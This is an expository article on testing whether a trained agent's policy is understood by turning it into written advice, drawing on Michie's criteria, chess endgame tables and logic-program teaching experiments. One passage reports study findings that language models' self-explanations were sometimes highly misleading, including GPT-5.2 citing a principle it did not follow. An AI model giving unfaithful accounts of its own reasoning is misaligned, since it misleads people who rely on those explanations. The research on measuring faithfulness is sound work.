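# Turning a trained agent's policy into written advice as a test of whether it has been understood

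## What the test asks and how to score it

One way to test whether someone understands a trained computer agent is to have them write down what it has learned as advice for someone else. For example, a researcher studies the games, and perhaps the inner workings, of an agent that plays a board game better than any person, then writes one page of advice. A player who has never seen the agent reads the page and plays a series of scored games. If this player does better than similar players who read a different page, the researcher has conveyed something the agent learned. If not, the advice may still be true, but it didn't help the player more than the other page helped its readers.

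Agents of this kind mostly learn by reinforcement learning. The program acts, receives a number called the reward (say 1 for a win and 0 for a loss), and adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, or state. A policy can be stored as a table with one row per state, an ordinary program, or a neural network. A network's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which nobody can simply read as ideas. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. Some game programs add tree search, which means that before moving they work through possible sequences of moves and replies and choose the move with the best prospects. Their play then comes from the network and the search together. This matters for advice because a person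 may be able to learn an idea from the network but cannot calculate many thousands of positions.

The teacher is the trained agent whose policy someone wants to explain, and the reader is the person or machine that receives the advice and then takes the test. Advice means written guidance general enough to apply to situations it does not list. This definition is meant to prevent cheating, since a list of the agent's moves in the test positions, or a copy of the agent itself, would raise any reader's score. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, faced this problem when they judged explanations by how well a student model learned to predict a teacher model, because an explanation consisting of all the teacher's weights would give the student perfect accuracy. They allowed only forms of explanation that people can understand, and they used students built differently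 from the teacher so that copied weights would be useless.

### Michie's three criteria

In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, proposed grading learning programs on more than their accuracy. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues restate his three grades in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data. A strong learner also puts what it has learned into explicit symbolic form, such as logical rules. An ultra-strong learner must also teach what it has learned to people, who must then perform better than people who have studied only the data.

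A program can be superhuman at its task and still fall in the weak grade. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, there, along with most modern machine learning.

The ultra-strong criterion is the first clear statement of the advice test. The strong criterion requires only that the output take a certain form, and a set of rules can have that form even if nobody can use it. The ultra-strong criterion measures the person instead of the machine, and it specifies a comparison group. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) concludes that explanation therefore becomes an empirical question, and that a developer's claim that a hypothesis is interpretable carries no weight until people have used the hypothesis correctly.

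Muggleton and colleagues, who ran the first experiments on the criterion, also defined it in a form experimenters can apply. Let *E* be a set of examples and *M(E)* the program that a machine learner *M* produces from them. One group of people briefly studies *E*, another briefly studies *M(E)*, and both then classify new cases without looking again at what they studied. The criterion compares the two groups' mean accuracies. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the self-taught group's score from that of the group given explanations, and allows any task score in place of accuracy. In its framework, a learner can earn the ultra-strong grade only if the difference is positive and a suitable statistical test supports it.

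Michie's criterion has to be loosened in two ways to fit a trained agent. First, it requires the learner itself to do the teaching, but a neural network that plays Go does not write advice, so a person or a second program has to write it. A good result then reflects more on the explanation and its writer than on the agent. Second, the criterion requires giving the comparison group the training data, but an agent that learns by reinforcement has no fixed set of labelled examples. The nearest equivalent is a record of its games.

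### The human window

Michie had already considered why some correct programs teach nothing. He introduced the idea of a human window in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning. II* (1982), and van Emden and Vellino explain it in full in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, using chess endgames as the example. For the ending of king and pawn against king, one program is a look-up table that pairs each position with a best move; a table published in 1977 had 98,304 entries. Another program contains only the rules of chess and searches the tree of moves to the end of the game. Both play perfectly, but they differ in what van Emden and Vellino, quoting Michie, call "the balance struck between calculation and memory".

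A person could easily follow the table's instructions by looking up each position, but the entries don't show why a move is good. Anyone can understand the searching program, but nobody can carry it out, because with ten choices a turn, three moves by each side already make a million lines of play. Other programs fall between these extremes. They group positions by recognisable features and attach a move to each group, or they break the ending into stages with a goal for each. A person can both understand and carry out some of these programs, and those make up the human window.

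The window is narrow because people are slow and forgetful compared with computers. In *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle*, Muggleton and Michie (1996) estimate, to within about 30 per cent, that people can hold seven items in short-term memory, take two seconds to recall a chunk of knowledge from long-term memory, and transfer 30 bits per second along any channel into or out of the brain.

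Michie's concern was practical. Van Emden and Vellino retell a case he used, from the Hoogovens steel company in the 1970s. The company put a rolling mill under computer control and kept its human operators as supervisors who could override the computer. The operators could not understand what the computer was doing. At first they were tempted to step in when it was running well. Later, having learned to stand back, they failed to step in when they should have.

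Because of the human window, a poor result on the advice test has more than one possible cause. The writer may have misunderstood the teacher, or may have understood it well but faced a task with no good strategy that a person can hold in mind. A machine reader has different limits, so the same advice can fail with people and succeed with a language model, or the reverse.

### Faithful, predictive and useful

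An explanation of an agent can be good in three ways, which people easily confuse. It is faithful if it states what drives the agent's choices. It is predictive, or has high simulatability, if it lets a reader predict what the agent will do. It is useful if it helps a reader do the task.

Pruthi and colleagues illustrate prediction with university admissions. An applicant studies past applications and the committee's decisions, then tries to predict its decisions on new ones. Comments from the committee help if they make those predictions more accurate, and a comment such as "We received far too many applications" does not help. The exercise does not test whether the applicant would make a good admissions officer, which would be a test of usefulness.

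An invented maze game shows how the two things in each pair can differ. In every maze, the exit happens to be to the east, behind a green tile. The agent's network responds only to the tile's green color. Training also left the agent with a habit of taking one step back before each turn. The table shows how well four explanations would work for a human reader.

| Explanation | Faithful | Predicts the agent | Helps the reader |
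|---|---|---|---|
| "Head east." | No | Yes, in these mazes | Yes |
| A printout of every weight | Yes | No | No |
| "It steps back before each turn." | No, it describes a habit and gives no cause | Yes, for many moves | No |
| "Keep your right hand on the wall." | No | No | Yes, if the walls all connect |

"Head east" is the troublesome entry. If someone moved the green tile and the exit to the west wall, the advice would no longer predict what the agent does or help the reader. This mistake won't show up in the scores unless at least one test maze has that layout.

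The literature contains less clear-cut versions of the same splits. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a system that highlights words to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their results improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. *Explainable AI* (2026) notes that some mathematically faithful explanations remain inaccessible to human experts, as the printout of weights does. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a subtler case, in which the reasoning a language model writes out before answering may be enough for an observer to reproduce the answer but omit a cue in the question that influenced the model.

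Researchers disagree about how sharply to separate these properties. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, treat predictive value as a measure of faithfulness, because a faithful account of a model's decision should help an observer predict its decisions on similar questions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, use prediction as a measure of usefulness, and ask whether explanations that are not strictly faithful can still help people predict what a model will do. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that a user's performance at a task is unrelated to faithfulness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition that makes the same distinction, in which a faithful explanation describes how the model decides, which is different from giving a correct argument for solving the task.

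The results of Mayne and colleagues are a reason to keep the words separate. Across 18 language models, explanations the models gave of their own answers improved predictions of what they would answer next. But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five of the predicting models went wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle run into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the women were in the vehicle's path and the men were to the side, it swerved into the men.

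### The recovered share

The advice test measures usefulness directly, so it needs a score for usefulness. A raw improvement will not do, because ten points mean one thing when the teacher is twelve points ahead and another when it is sixty ahead. Let *A* be the reader's score with the extracted advice, *C* the reader's score with control advice, and *T* the teacher's own score. Control advice is a text of similar length that does not come from the teacher's policy. Then

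recovered share = (*A* − *C*) / (*T* − *C*).

The formula is specific to this reference and is not an established measure. It gives the fraction of the teacher's lead that the reader gains from the advice. In an invented example with *A* = 60, *C* = 45 and *T* = 90, the advice adds 15 points and the teacher's lead is 45 points, so the recovered share is one third.

The control text shows how much of the improvement would come from any sensible page about the game. Suppose that a reader with no page scores 40. Of the 20 points gained by a reader who scores 60 with the advice, 5 would come from having any such page. Michie's criterion would also require a group of readers who study the teacher's games and receive no advice. If they scored 62, the advice would fail his criterion despite its recovered share of one third, because readers would have done better by studying the games alone.

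Mayne and colleagues use a formula of the same form for prediction. Their Normalized Simulatability Gain divides the improvement in predictive accuracy by the largest improvement possible, which is the distance from the baseline to perfect accuracy. The models in their study scored between 11 and 37 per cent. The recovered share uses the teacher's score instead of a perfect score, so a reader who matches the teacher gets a share of 1, and a reader who outscores the teacher gets more than 1.

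A share below zero means the advice did harm. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) reports experiments with simple two-person games in which some people did significantly worse with a machine-learned theory than others did on their own. The harmful theory fell outside what the study calls a cognitive window, a limit on what a learner can absorb and apply.

The share becomes erratic when the teacher's lead is small. With *C* = 45 and *T* = 90, an error of one point in *A* moves the share by about 0.02; with *T* = 48, the same error moves it by a third. The share also depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose chess players are rated 1500 with control advice and 1600 with extracted advice, and the teacher is rated 2400. Measured in rating points, the players have recovered 11 per cent of the lead. Measured by expected results against an opponent rated 1500, which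 are about 50, 64 and 99 per cent, they have recovered 28 per cent. Both figures are correct, but they should not be compared with each other.

The recovered share also depends on the reader, not just the page. Hong and Roth found that explanations raised a weaker language model's predictive accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, since the stronger model could already predict much without help. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared language models acting as judges with a smaller model trained on the explanations. When the explanations used stock sentences to describe how important individual words were, the gains with the judges did not carry over to the trained model.

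### Why an impression is not enough

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks have learned, want a test like this because explanations are easy to produce and hard to check. Some of them have set the field the challenge of learning everything that a strong Go program has learned, which would require a way to tell knowledge from a plausible story. Pruthi and colleagues complained in 2020 that researchers had supported many explanation methods only by looking at a few examples. They also compared seven popular methods that mark the words behind a model's decision about a text. Two methods would agree on 10 per cent of their top words by chance. Most pairs agreed on 11 to 30 per cent, and the closest pair on 49 per cent. A reader who saw only one method's output might well have found it convincing.

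Ai and colleagues found that graders' ratings of explanations disagreed with how well people performed after reading them. They had language models write explanations of a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits. Three language models, two of which had also written some of the explanations, graded them. On two tasks from earlier experiments, the graders rated explanations produced in the same way above the hand-crafted ones that had helped people learn those tasks. The researchers then tested 144 people, some of whom received the machine-written explanations, some the experts' and some none. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem. In an exploratory analysis of the people who had started out well, the experts' brief explanations helped with the circuits, but the machine-written ones did not.

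## Chess endgame tables: perfect play that resisted explanation

Chess endgames gave Michie and his colleagues a source of perfect play to learn from. When only a few pieces remain, a computer can work out the correct result of every possible position and store the results in a tablebase. A program that plays from a complete tablebase never misses a win. Its policy comes from exhaustive calculation rather than training, but it raises the same difficulty as a trained agent because its play is better than any person's and comes with no explanation.

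### Working backwards from checkmate

*The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983) describes the standard method, which starts from finished games and takes moves back. Suppose White is the stronger side. The program first marks every position in which Black is to move and has already lost. It then marks as a White win any position from which White can move into one of these. Because Black will pick the best reply, a position with Black to move counts as lost only when every legal move leads to a position already marked as a White win. The program therefore counts the replies it has ruled out. It keeps taking back White and Black moves in turn until a pass marks nothing new. White cannot force a win from any position that is still unmarked.

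Let *d*(*p*) be the number of single moves, or plies, that remain from position *p* when both sides play as well as possible. Then

- *d*(*p*) = 0 if Black is to move and has already lost;
- *d*(*p*) = 1 + the smallest *d*(*q*) among the won positions *q* that White can reach, if White is to move;
- *d*(*p*) = 1 + the largest *d*(*q*) among the positions *q* that Black can reach, if Black is to move and all of them are won for White.

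To play perfectly, White moves to the position with the smallest number. Shapiro's table for king and pawn against king covers 83,622 legal positions with Black to move. White wins 48,795 of them, and the longest win takes 19 moves.

This calculation doesn't use ideas like driving a king to the edge or guarding a pawn. Each number depends only on the numbers next to it. The three lines above are therefore a faithful account of why the program chose a move, but nobody could learn to play the ending from them. Any advice drawn from the table has to add ideas that the table does not contain.

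Making the table smaller does not supply these ideas. Shapiro cites a 1977 program by Don Beal that uses 48 rules to sort king-and-pawn positions into wins and draws. The rules are correct, but people who inspect them cannot understand them. Shapiro found the explanation in the standard textbook, by Averbakh and Maizelis, clear and complete for a human player but too vague to specify correct play.

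### Roycroft against the two bishops

John Roycroft, who edited the endgame magazine *EG*, was about as well qualified as anyone to study an endgame table. Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett had tested him on king and rook against king and knight, an ending that nobody fully knew before a computer solved it. He claimed to have mastered the winning side, and in the test he played every move perfectly.

The endgame of king and two bishops against king and knight has one more piece and is far harder. Textbooks had called it a draw since 1851, because the defender could set up a fortress that Kling and Horwitz described, with the knight beside a corner square and the king close by. In 1983 Ken Thompson of Bell Labs, at Roycroft's suggestion, computed the table for some 250 million positions. Almost all of them were wins for the bishops, and the longest win takes 66 moves.

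Roycroft published a first description of one of these longest wins that November, in five phases. White frees a trapped piece, which can take a dozen moves. Black retreats towards the fortress for about 14 moves, and White needs about 8 more to force the king out of it. Then come more than 20 moves that Roycroft called "complex, fluid, lengthy and difficult", with stretches of "excruciating slowness and mystery". The last dozen moves or so win the knight. Roycroft described what happens at the start and end of the win, but not in the middle, where a player would most need help.

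The experiment that followed took place at the Turing Institute in Glasgow, where Michie was chief scientist. Roycroft's own account appears in a report by Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*. From October 1984 Roycroft studied the ending privately, with minimal access to the table, and kept a protocol of more than 200 pages. In 1985 he played ten test positions against the table and won eight, with a move efficiency of 38 per cent, so his wins were far from the shortest available. He then studied with unlimited access, which let him look up every best move in any legal position and the number of moves still needed. After this he took a second test.

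Michie and Hayes-Michie give no figures for their overall verdict, which is that Roycroft could not master the entire ending but had achieved "at least partial mastery". The experiment had only one player and no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of his improvement came from the table and how much from further practice. It does show that being able to consult a perfect table about any position did not bring a leading specialist to perfect play in this ending, although he had reached that standard with rook against knight.

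In a study that Michie and Hayes-Michie reprint, Stephen Muggleton turned part of Roycroft's commentary into a small program. He took four features of the position and four kinds of move from Roycroft's phrases, and used 13 example sequences of play. The program formed a plan with five states, and Roycroft judged its structure intuitively correct. But it covered only freeing the trapped bishop in at most 12 moves, which Roycroft could already explain.

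The group then tried an even harder ending, queen against two bishops. Roycroft sent thirteen chess masters a 71-move win from the table and asked them to describe its main features, with his own five phases as a model. Three replied. One saw no phases, only recurring features such as the queen's sudden long moves to control important squares. Another saw three phases, of 10, 33 and 28 moves, and likened the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen. The third placed the breaks at moves 5, 24 and 60 but then asked, "we 'invent' phases and short manoeuvres, but are they really there?"

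This master suspected that there is no organised pattern for finding the manoeuvres in the right order, but still thought that teachers should devise patterns, "real or imaginary", if they helped players win. The two masters who found phases did not agree on any of the boundaries between them. A division like theirs may help a player, but it cannot accurately describe the table, which has no phases.

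### Textbook instructions for bishop and knight

Mate with bishop and knight against a bare king is difficult but within human reach. The longest win takes 33 moves, and the rules of chess allow 50. White can force mate only in a corner of the bishop's colour, so the defender heads for a corner of the other colour. Chess books divide the task into driving the king to the edge, forcing it into a corner of the bishop's colour and giving mate. Some players who know this outline still fail. Guid (2010), in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, mentions the grandmaster Epishin, who could only draw the ending in a 2001 league game.

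Earlier researchers had tried to extract rules from the table for this ending that would preserve its shortest wins. Jaap van den Herik and a colleague had very limited success in 1986 and described the task as extremely difficult. Sadikov and Bratko, in Ljubljana, instead wanted play that reached its goals reliably, as a human expert's does, even if it took longer. In *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases* (2006), they proposed a way to divide an endgame automatically into stages with different objectives and to learn a separate scoring function for each stage.

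In 2009 the two of them, with Matej Guid and Martin Možina, went on to produce written advice. Guid's thesis describes the method in full. Its basis is argument-based machine learning, in which an expert gives reasons for decisions about individual examples and a program uses those reasons when it forms general rules. The rules here have the form

IF preconditions THEN goal

and both halves use features of the position that a chess player would recognise, such as the distance between the kings.

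The loop between program and expert, a player with the title of FIDE master, runs as follows.

1. The program selects a position that its current rules handle badly. The expert names a goal for White there and gives reasons for it.
2. Someone translates the answer into features, adding a new feature if the existing ones cannot express it.
3. The program forms a rule from the argument, and may add conditions of its own.
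4. It looks for counterexamples, which are positions where White can reach the goal but ends up further from mate. It shows the expert the one with the longest distance to mate.
5. The expert either accepts that play as reasonable or changes the rule.

In one round, the program had suggested reducing the black king's distance from the edge in a position where White could do so and still end up further from mate. The expert had no objection to this goal, but thought a student would learn more from building a barrier and then squeezing the king into the corner. No existing feature measured this, so the expert's answer led to a new one, the king's area. It equals eight times the number of the farthest diagonal the black king can reach, counting from the correct corner, plus the number of squares the king can reach on that diagonal. The argument also had to include the condition that White make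 the area as small as possible, because otherwise a clumsy knight move would have satisfied it too.

The program then found a bishop move that restricted the king but left mate ten moves away, compared with eight after a king move. The expert was asked, in effect, whether a student should be reprimanded for the bishop move, and said no. People usually win such endings by reaching one intermediate goal after another, and the goals are worth remembering even if reaching them takes a few extra moves. The expert was to reject a slow move only if it made no overall progress towards mate.

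The program's additions came from the distances in the table. In a simpler ending, king and rook against king, the expert suggested confining the black king when it was near the edge. The program added that the black king should not get farther from the edge, because letting it escape made the win take longer.

The finished advice for bishop and knight is a list of goals. At every turn the player should pursue the highest one that is achievable:

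1. Give checkmate.
2. Prepare the knight for the final checks.
3. Confine the black king to two squares at the right corner.
4. Build a barrier around that corner and shrink the area inside it.
5. Approach the black king from the centre of the board.
6. Block its way to the wrong corner.
7. Push it towards the right corner.
8. Push it towards the edge.
9. Bring the white king closer.
10. Bring the knight closer.

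If none of these is possible, the player should at least keep the kings close together.

The sixth goal shows how Guid reduced a rule to a sentence. The rule applies when the black king is on the edge. The black king must then stay there, the knight must keep off the edge, the white king must remain more central than the black king (unless the black king is far from the right corner), and Black's room towards the wrong corner must shrink as much as possible. Guid kept only the part that describes progress, "Block the way to the wrong corner", which is easy to remember because it omits most of the rule. Guid expected a human player to work out the rest eventually.

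### What the evaluation measured

Guid and his colleagues tested the rules on 100 random positions, each at least 28 moves from mate, against a perfect defender. A program used the rules to choose goals and searched six plies ahead (three moves by each side), which the expert had judged club players could calculate. The program mated in all 100 games. When several moves achieved a goal, the researchers chose between them by distance to mate. Games averaged 32 moves when they always chose the quickest and 38 when they always chose the slowest. Three strong chess programs of the time, limited to the same six plies, failed to mate within 50 moves from any of the positions.

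The slow games are the better evidence because the table's help with choosing moves worked against White in them. They show that the goals contain enough information to win if a player can tell which ones are achievable. The program determined which were achievable by exhaustive search. A student has to do this mentally, using the short sentences instead of the full rules, and may try to block a corner before the position permits it.

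The researchers relied on the opinions of three chess teachers, including the selectors of Slovenia's women's and youth squads, to evaluate the advice itself. All three found the concepts useful and the strategy suitable for teaching. Ai and colleagues later found a mismatch between ratings and performance, so the teachers' approval is not a measure of learning.

Four grandmasters judged the style of play in the rook ending, but not in the bishop and knight ending. They watched 30 games, including ten played by a program using rules made by the same method and ten played by a tablebase. Without knowing which was which, they rated how human White's play looked on a scale from 1 to 10.

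| Player of the white pieces | Grandmaster 1 | Grandmaster 2 | Grandmaster 3 | Grandmaster 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with the learned rules | 4.1 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| Tablebase | 2.2 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

All four found the rules' play more humanlike, though the first was less impressed than the others. Play that looks human is probably easier to follow, but the ratings do not show that anyone could learn it.

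The 2009 paper reports no trial with learners, and neither does the fuller account in Guid's thesis. *Building an Intelligent Tutoring System for Chess Endgames* (Guid, Možina and colleagues, 2013) describes a website built on slightly adapted versions of the rules. A student could practise each goal with feedback or play against the computer without interruption. The site displayed an estimate of the student's mastery of each rule, using settings that the developers had chosen by hand with a chess expert's help. It could also record what students did and how long they took, but Guid and colleagues left the evaluation of its educational effect to future work.

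A trial would have been easy to score. If every learner started from won positions, the teacher's success rate would be 100 per cent. The control group would read the three-stage outline in ordinary chess books. The recovered share would be the fraction of positions won by readers of the ten goals minus the fraction won by readers of the outline, divided by the fraction that readers of the outline failed to win.

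### Rules that print their own commentary

A quarter of a century earlier, Shapiro had tried to have a program produce the explanation as it ran. He used ID3, a learning program that takes positions described by features and labelled as won or not won. From these it builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends by classifying the position. Trees learned in one piece could be entirely accurate and still make no sense to chess players.

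In Shapiro's remedy, structured induction, an expert first lists the considerations that decide the result and splits any that are too complicated to program directly. For each part, the expert supplies examples from which ID3 builds a small decision tree. Once the expert approves the tree, it is named and used as a single question in the tree above it. Shapiro applied this method to king and pawn against king and rook, with the pawn one step from promotion and White to move. The finished rule classifies positions by whether White can win but does not choose moves, so it is only part of a policy.

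Shapiro used a method suggested by Michie, called self-commenting, to generate explanations from the rule. The expert attaches a question in English to the start of each tree and each feature test, and an answer to each possible outcome. As the program judges a position, it prints the questions and answers in the order it reaches them. In one example, White cannot win because Black has a double attack that delays the pawn. The printout runs through nineteen questions, many about threats that are absent, and answers the opening question only at the end.

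Shapiro also set out two rearrangements of this text. One puts the facts before the conclusions they support. The other, which Ivan Bratko suggested, also drops every test that did not affect the verdict, leaving four facts about the kings, the double attack that follows from them, the resulting delay and the verdict. Kopec, by then a US national master, liked the shortest version best and the raw printout least. This is one expert's preference, and Shapiro noted that the short version might omit something important to a reader with a different rule in mind.

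The expert wrote every question and answer beforehand, and the learned trees determined only which ones appeared and in what order. The commentary also covers one position at a time, so a student would have to read many examples to get general advice from it.

### The table's share and the expert's

Shapiro's two experiments used their tables differently, so comparing them shows what a table adds. For the rook ending, people supplied both the concepts and the 325 examples before the table was available. The table later showed that the rule misjudged 15 of 209,718 positions, and correcting the rule took two hours. The rule also exposed a mistake in the table, whose makers had counted a stalemate as a win because they assumed that White could always avoid it by promoting the pawn to a rook.

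In the king-and-pawn ending, the table gave the result of each position, and an expert chose the features used to describe it. The hardest part concerned pawns at the side of the board, where the textbook's guidance was inadequate. Shapiro and the expert began with four features. The table repeatedly revealed clashes, in which two positions had the same description but different results. For each clash, the expert had to find a distinction that the features had missed. After eight rounds they had ten features and no clashes.

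Guid's bishop-and-knight advice also came partly from the expert and partly from the table. The expert came up with the barrier and decided to accept a slower win. The table supplied the distances that exposed bad goals, and it selected the moves in the simulated games from which the researchers took their diagrams. Guid reports that the expert could not have given such precise instructions at the outset and was unaware of some of the concepts that ended up in them, so the exchange did produce something new. But having to defend a plan against awkward positions may also have led the expert to put into words things already known from practice. In that case, the table would have contributed more by prompting the expert than by supplying the content of the advice.

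A learner trial could separate these contributions by adding a comparison between two groups of students. One group would read the instructions the expert wrote before working with the program, and the other would read the finished goals. If both groups won equally often, the table would have added nothing to the expert's own knowledge of the ending that students could use.

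## Logic programs taught to people

Inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning, produces rules that a person can read, unlike a chess tablebase, which contains no ideas that a writer could copy out. Turning these rules into advice takes little more than translation. If the advice fails, the writer is less likely to have misdescribed the program than they would be with a neural network.

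### From examples to a readable rule

An inductive logic programming system starts with background facts, examples for which some relation holds, and examples for which it does not. It searches for rules that, together with the facts, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Suppose the facts are that Ann is a parent of Bob and Bob is a parent of Carol. Ann and Carol are a positive example of "grandparent", and Ann and Bob are a negative one. The system could then produce this rule:

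`grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).`

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma between the two conditions means "and". In English, X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. The rule doesn't name specific people, so it applies to any family.

Metagol, a system used in several of the experiments below, narrows the search with templates. One template has the form "P(x, y) if Q(x, z) and R(z, y)". To learn the rule above, Metagol only has to fill in grandparent for P and parent for both Q and R.

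Metagol can also invent relations. If the facts mention only mothers and fathers, a definition of grandparent needs four rules, one for each combination. With an invented relation that covers both mothers and fathers, it needs only three. For great-grandparents, the invented relation reduces the number of rules from eight to three. But Metagol gives the relation a meaningless label such as p1, so the reader has to work out that p1 means "parent".

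### The first test of Michie's criterion

Muggleton and colleagues modelled their measure of comprehensibility on school reading tests, in which a pupil reads a passage and answers questions about it. Their first experiment, published in 2018, examined the effect of invented relations. In it, 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, who had taken a course in Prolog, the language of the rule above, read programs for grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Each program was named p to hide its meaning, and the students answered seven questions about each. Some students saw the words "mother" and "father" in the rules, and others saw meaningless labels. Every student saw the invented relation p1 in two of the four programs. The programs were shown again with the questions, so the students had to apply the rules but not memorise them.

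Familiar words helped, but the unnamed relation p1 did not help overall. It came closest to helping with great-grandparent, where it shortens the program most, but only among students who saw meaningless labels and answered the questions before being asked what the program meant. Even there, the improvement was not statistically significant by the usual threshold. Students who could say what a program meant answered more questions correctly, but asking students to name it first did not raise their scores.

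The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion. The researchers disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in an imaginary chemistry. Of 43 students, 22 first studied examples, tried to write down the rule and took a test. They then read Metagol's four rules and took an equivalent test. The other 21 did an unrelated task before reading the rules. Only one of the 22 worked out the correct rule from the examples, and the researchers excluded this student from the scores.

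| Students | What they had studied | Mean score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 who began with examples | Examples | 1.76 |
| The same 21 | Examples, then the learned rules | 5.24 |
| 21 who began with the rules | The learned rules | 4.33 |

The cleanest comparison is between the scores of 4.33 and 1.76, because neither group had taken the test before. If the examples count as control advice and the program's perfect score as the teacher's, readers of the rules recovered 49 per cent of the teacher's lead over the control group.

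*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* credits Muggleton and colleagues with the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. The conditions they chose were favourable because the students knew Prolog and the program had only four rules. The students only had to say whether a relation held between two given objects or find objects for which it held, whereas a game player has to choose a move and consider the replies to it.

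### A game strategy that helped and harmed

Lun Ai and four colleagues applied the test to noughts and crosses. In three pilot trials, with British undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and people recruited online, they found no consistent effect of explanations. They thought that the adults already knew the game too well and that the amount of information had overwhelmed the pupils.

They therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game. Nine territories lie on three islands, and each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The three islands and five resources correspond to the grid's eight winning lines, so the two games have the same structure.

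A program called MIPlain learned the strategy by playing noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. The researchers gave it definitions of a legal move, a won board and a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. It learned how to win in one move, then in two, then in three:

- To win in one, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you exactly two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
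- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair. Once your opponent has blocked it, you must be able to win in two.

An earlier program, MIGO, learned without the idea of a pair. Its rule for a two-move win requires a player to check that every possible reply still allows an immediate win. Counting pairs replaces that search. The researchers supplied this shortcut, much as Guid's chess expert supplied the barrier, and MIPlain learned how to use it.

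The researchers translated the rules into sentences and diagrams, making some adjustments by hand. All participants learned what a pair was and answered 15 questions, five for each length of win. They then trained on nine positions, choosing between two moves each time and finding out which was right. Only the explanation group saw the reasons, including why the other move was wrong. Everyone then answered rotated and reflected versions of the first 15 questions.

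The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online whose first scores were neither very high nor very low. Half received explanations and half learned alone. The explanations made no significant difference on one-move wins. On two-move wins, the explanation group did better (p = 0.028, so chance alone would produce a difference this large in about 3 per cent of such experiments). On three-move wins, the groups started level, but the explanation group's performance fell after training (p = 0.005).

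With three kinds of question, a strict correction for multiple tests would require p below about 0.017. Only the harm meets that threshold. A smaller trial with university students found no significant effects, but its analysis covered only nine people, two of whom had learned without explanations.

Some participants also described their strategies in writing. Among people recruited online, only 2 of the explanation group's 37 descriptions of two-move wins were high quality, compared with 1 of 33 from the others. Nobody in any group gave a high-quality description of a three-move win.

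The three-move rule comes from the program that plays the game, is correct, and covers every step the player needs. People still did worse after studying it, so a correct and complete program can fail as advice even when its explanation is faithful.

### How much a reader can hold and carry out

Ai and colleagues account for these results with two limits, which together form their cognitive window. The first applies to learning. They treat a learner as someone searching through possible programs, and estimate the number of candidates as

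*m*<sup>*n*</sup> × *p*<sup>(1+*j*)*n*</sup>,

where *n* is the number of rules in the program, *m* the number of templates, *p* the number of basic relations and *j* the largest number of conditions in a template. For MIPlain they use *m* = 4, *p* = 2 and *j* = 2, so the number is 32<sup>*n*</sup>. That is about a thousand candidates for two rules, a million for four, and 34 billion for the seven rules in the full three-move strategy.

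The researchers' explanation for the harm is that a reader who cannot absorb the whole strategy may learn only part of it. For example, a player might remember to make one pair but forget to check what happens after the opponent blocks it. This player could easily choose worse moves than someone relying on their own judgement.

The second limit applies to carrying out the strategy. The researchers count the symbols a person must keep in mind at each step. A board takes 10 symbols, one for each square and one for the board itself. Working out a single move takes 34: 12 to pose the question, 21 to hold the boards before and after the move, and 1 to register success. An explanation can help only if following it takes fewer symbols than solving the problem with the fewest possible concepts.

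For one-move wins, following the rule takes as much effort as finding the move without it, so the explanation should not help. The explanation should help with two-move wins, because the rule is short and counting pairs takes less effort than checking replies. The three-move rule also saves effort when someone carries it out, but it is too long to learn.

This account fits all three results, but the researchers estimated the first limit from the same experiment. They put it at two rules for the people recruited online and four for the students, based on the strategies participants wrote down. The model of learning as search is also questionable, because someone who has just read a rule does not need to search for it. A simple limit on memory could explain the harm equally well.

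If the limit varies between readers, no single text will suit everyone, whatever the limit's source. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends that a system that makes discoveries model what each recipient already knows and adapt its teaching to that.

### Teaching the parts first

If a program is too long to learn at once, a teacher can divide it into parts. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tried this with merge sort, which sorts a list by merging short sorted lists into longer ones. A version of Metagol needed five rules to define sorting from scratch, but only three if it had already learned to merge. The researchers expected people to benefit from learning to merge first, too.

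Participants arranged pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two at a time. Some learned to merge and then to sort, and others did the reverse. Within each order, about half received words and pictures explaining the learned rules for merging. The analysis covered the 79 of 124 recruits who scored near the average on a reasoning test, in four groups of 19 or 20.

People who learned merging first were significantly better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting, and they did not increase the advantage of learning merging first.

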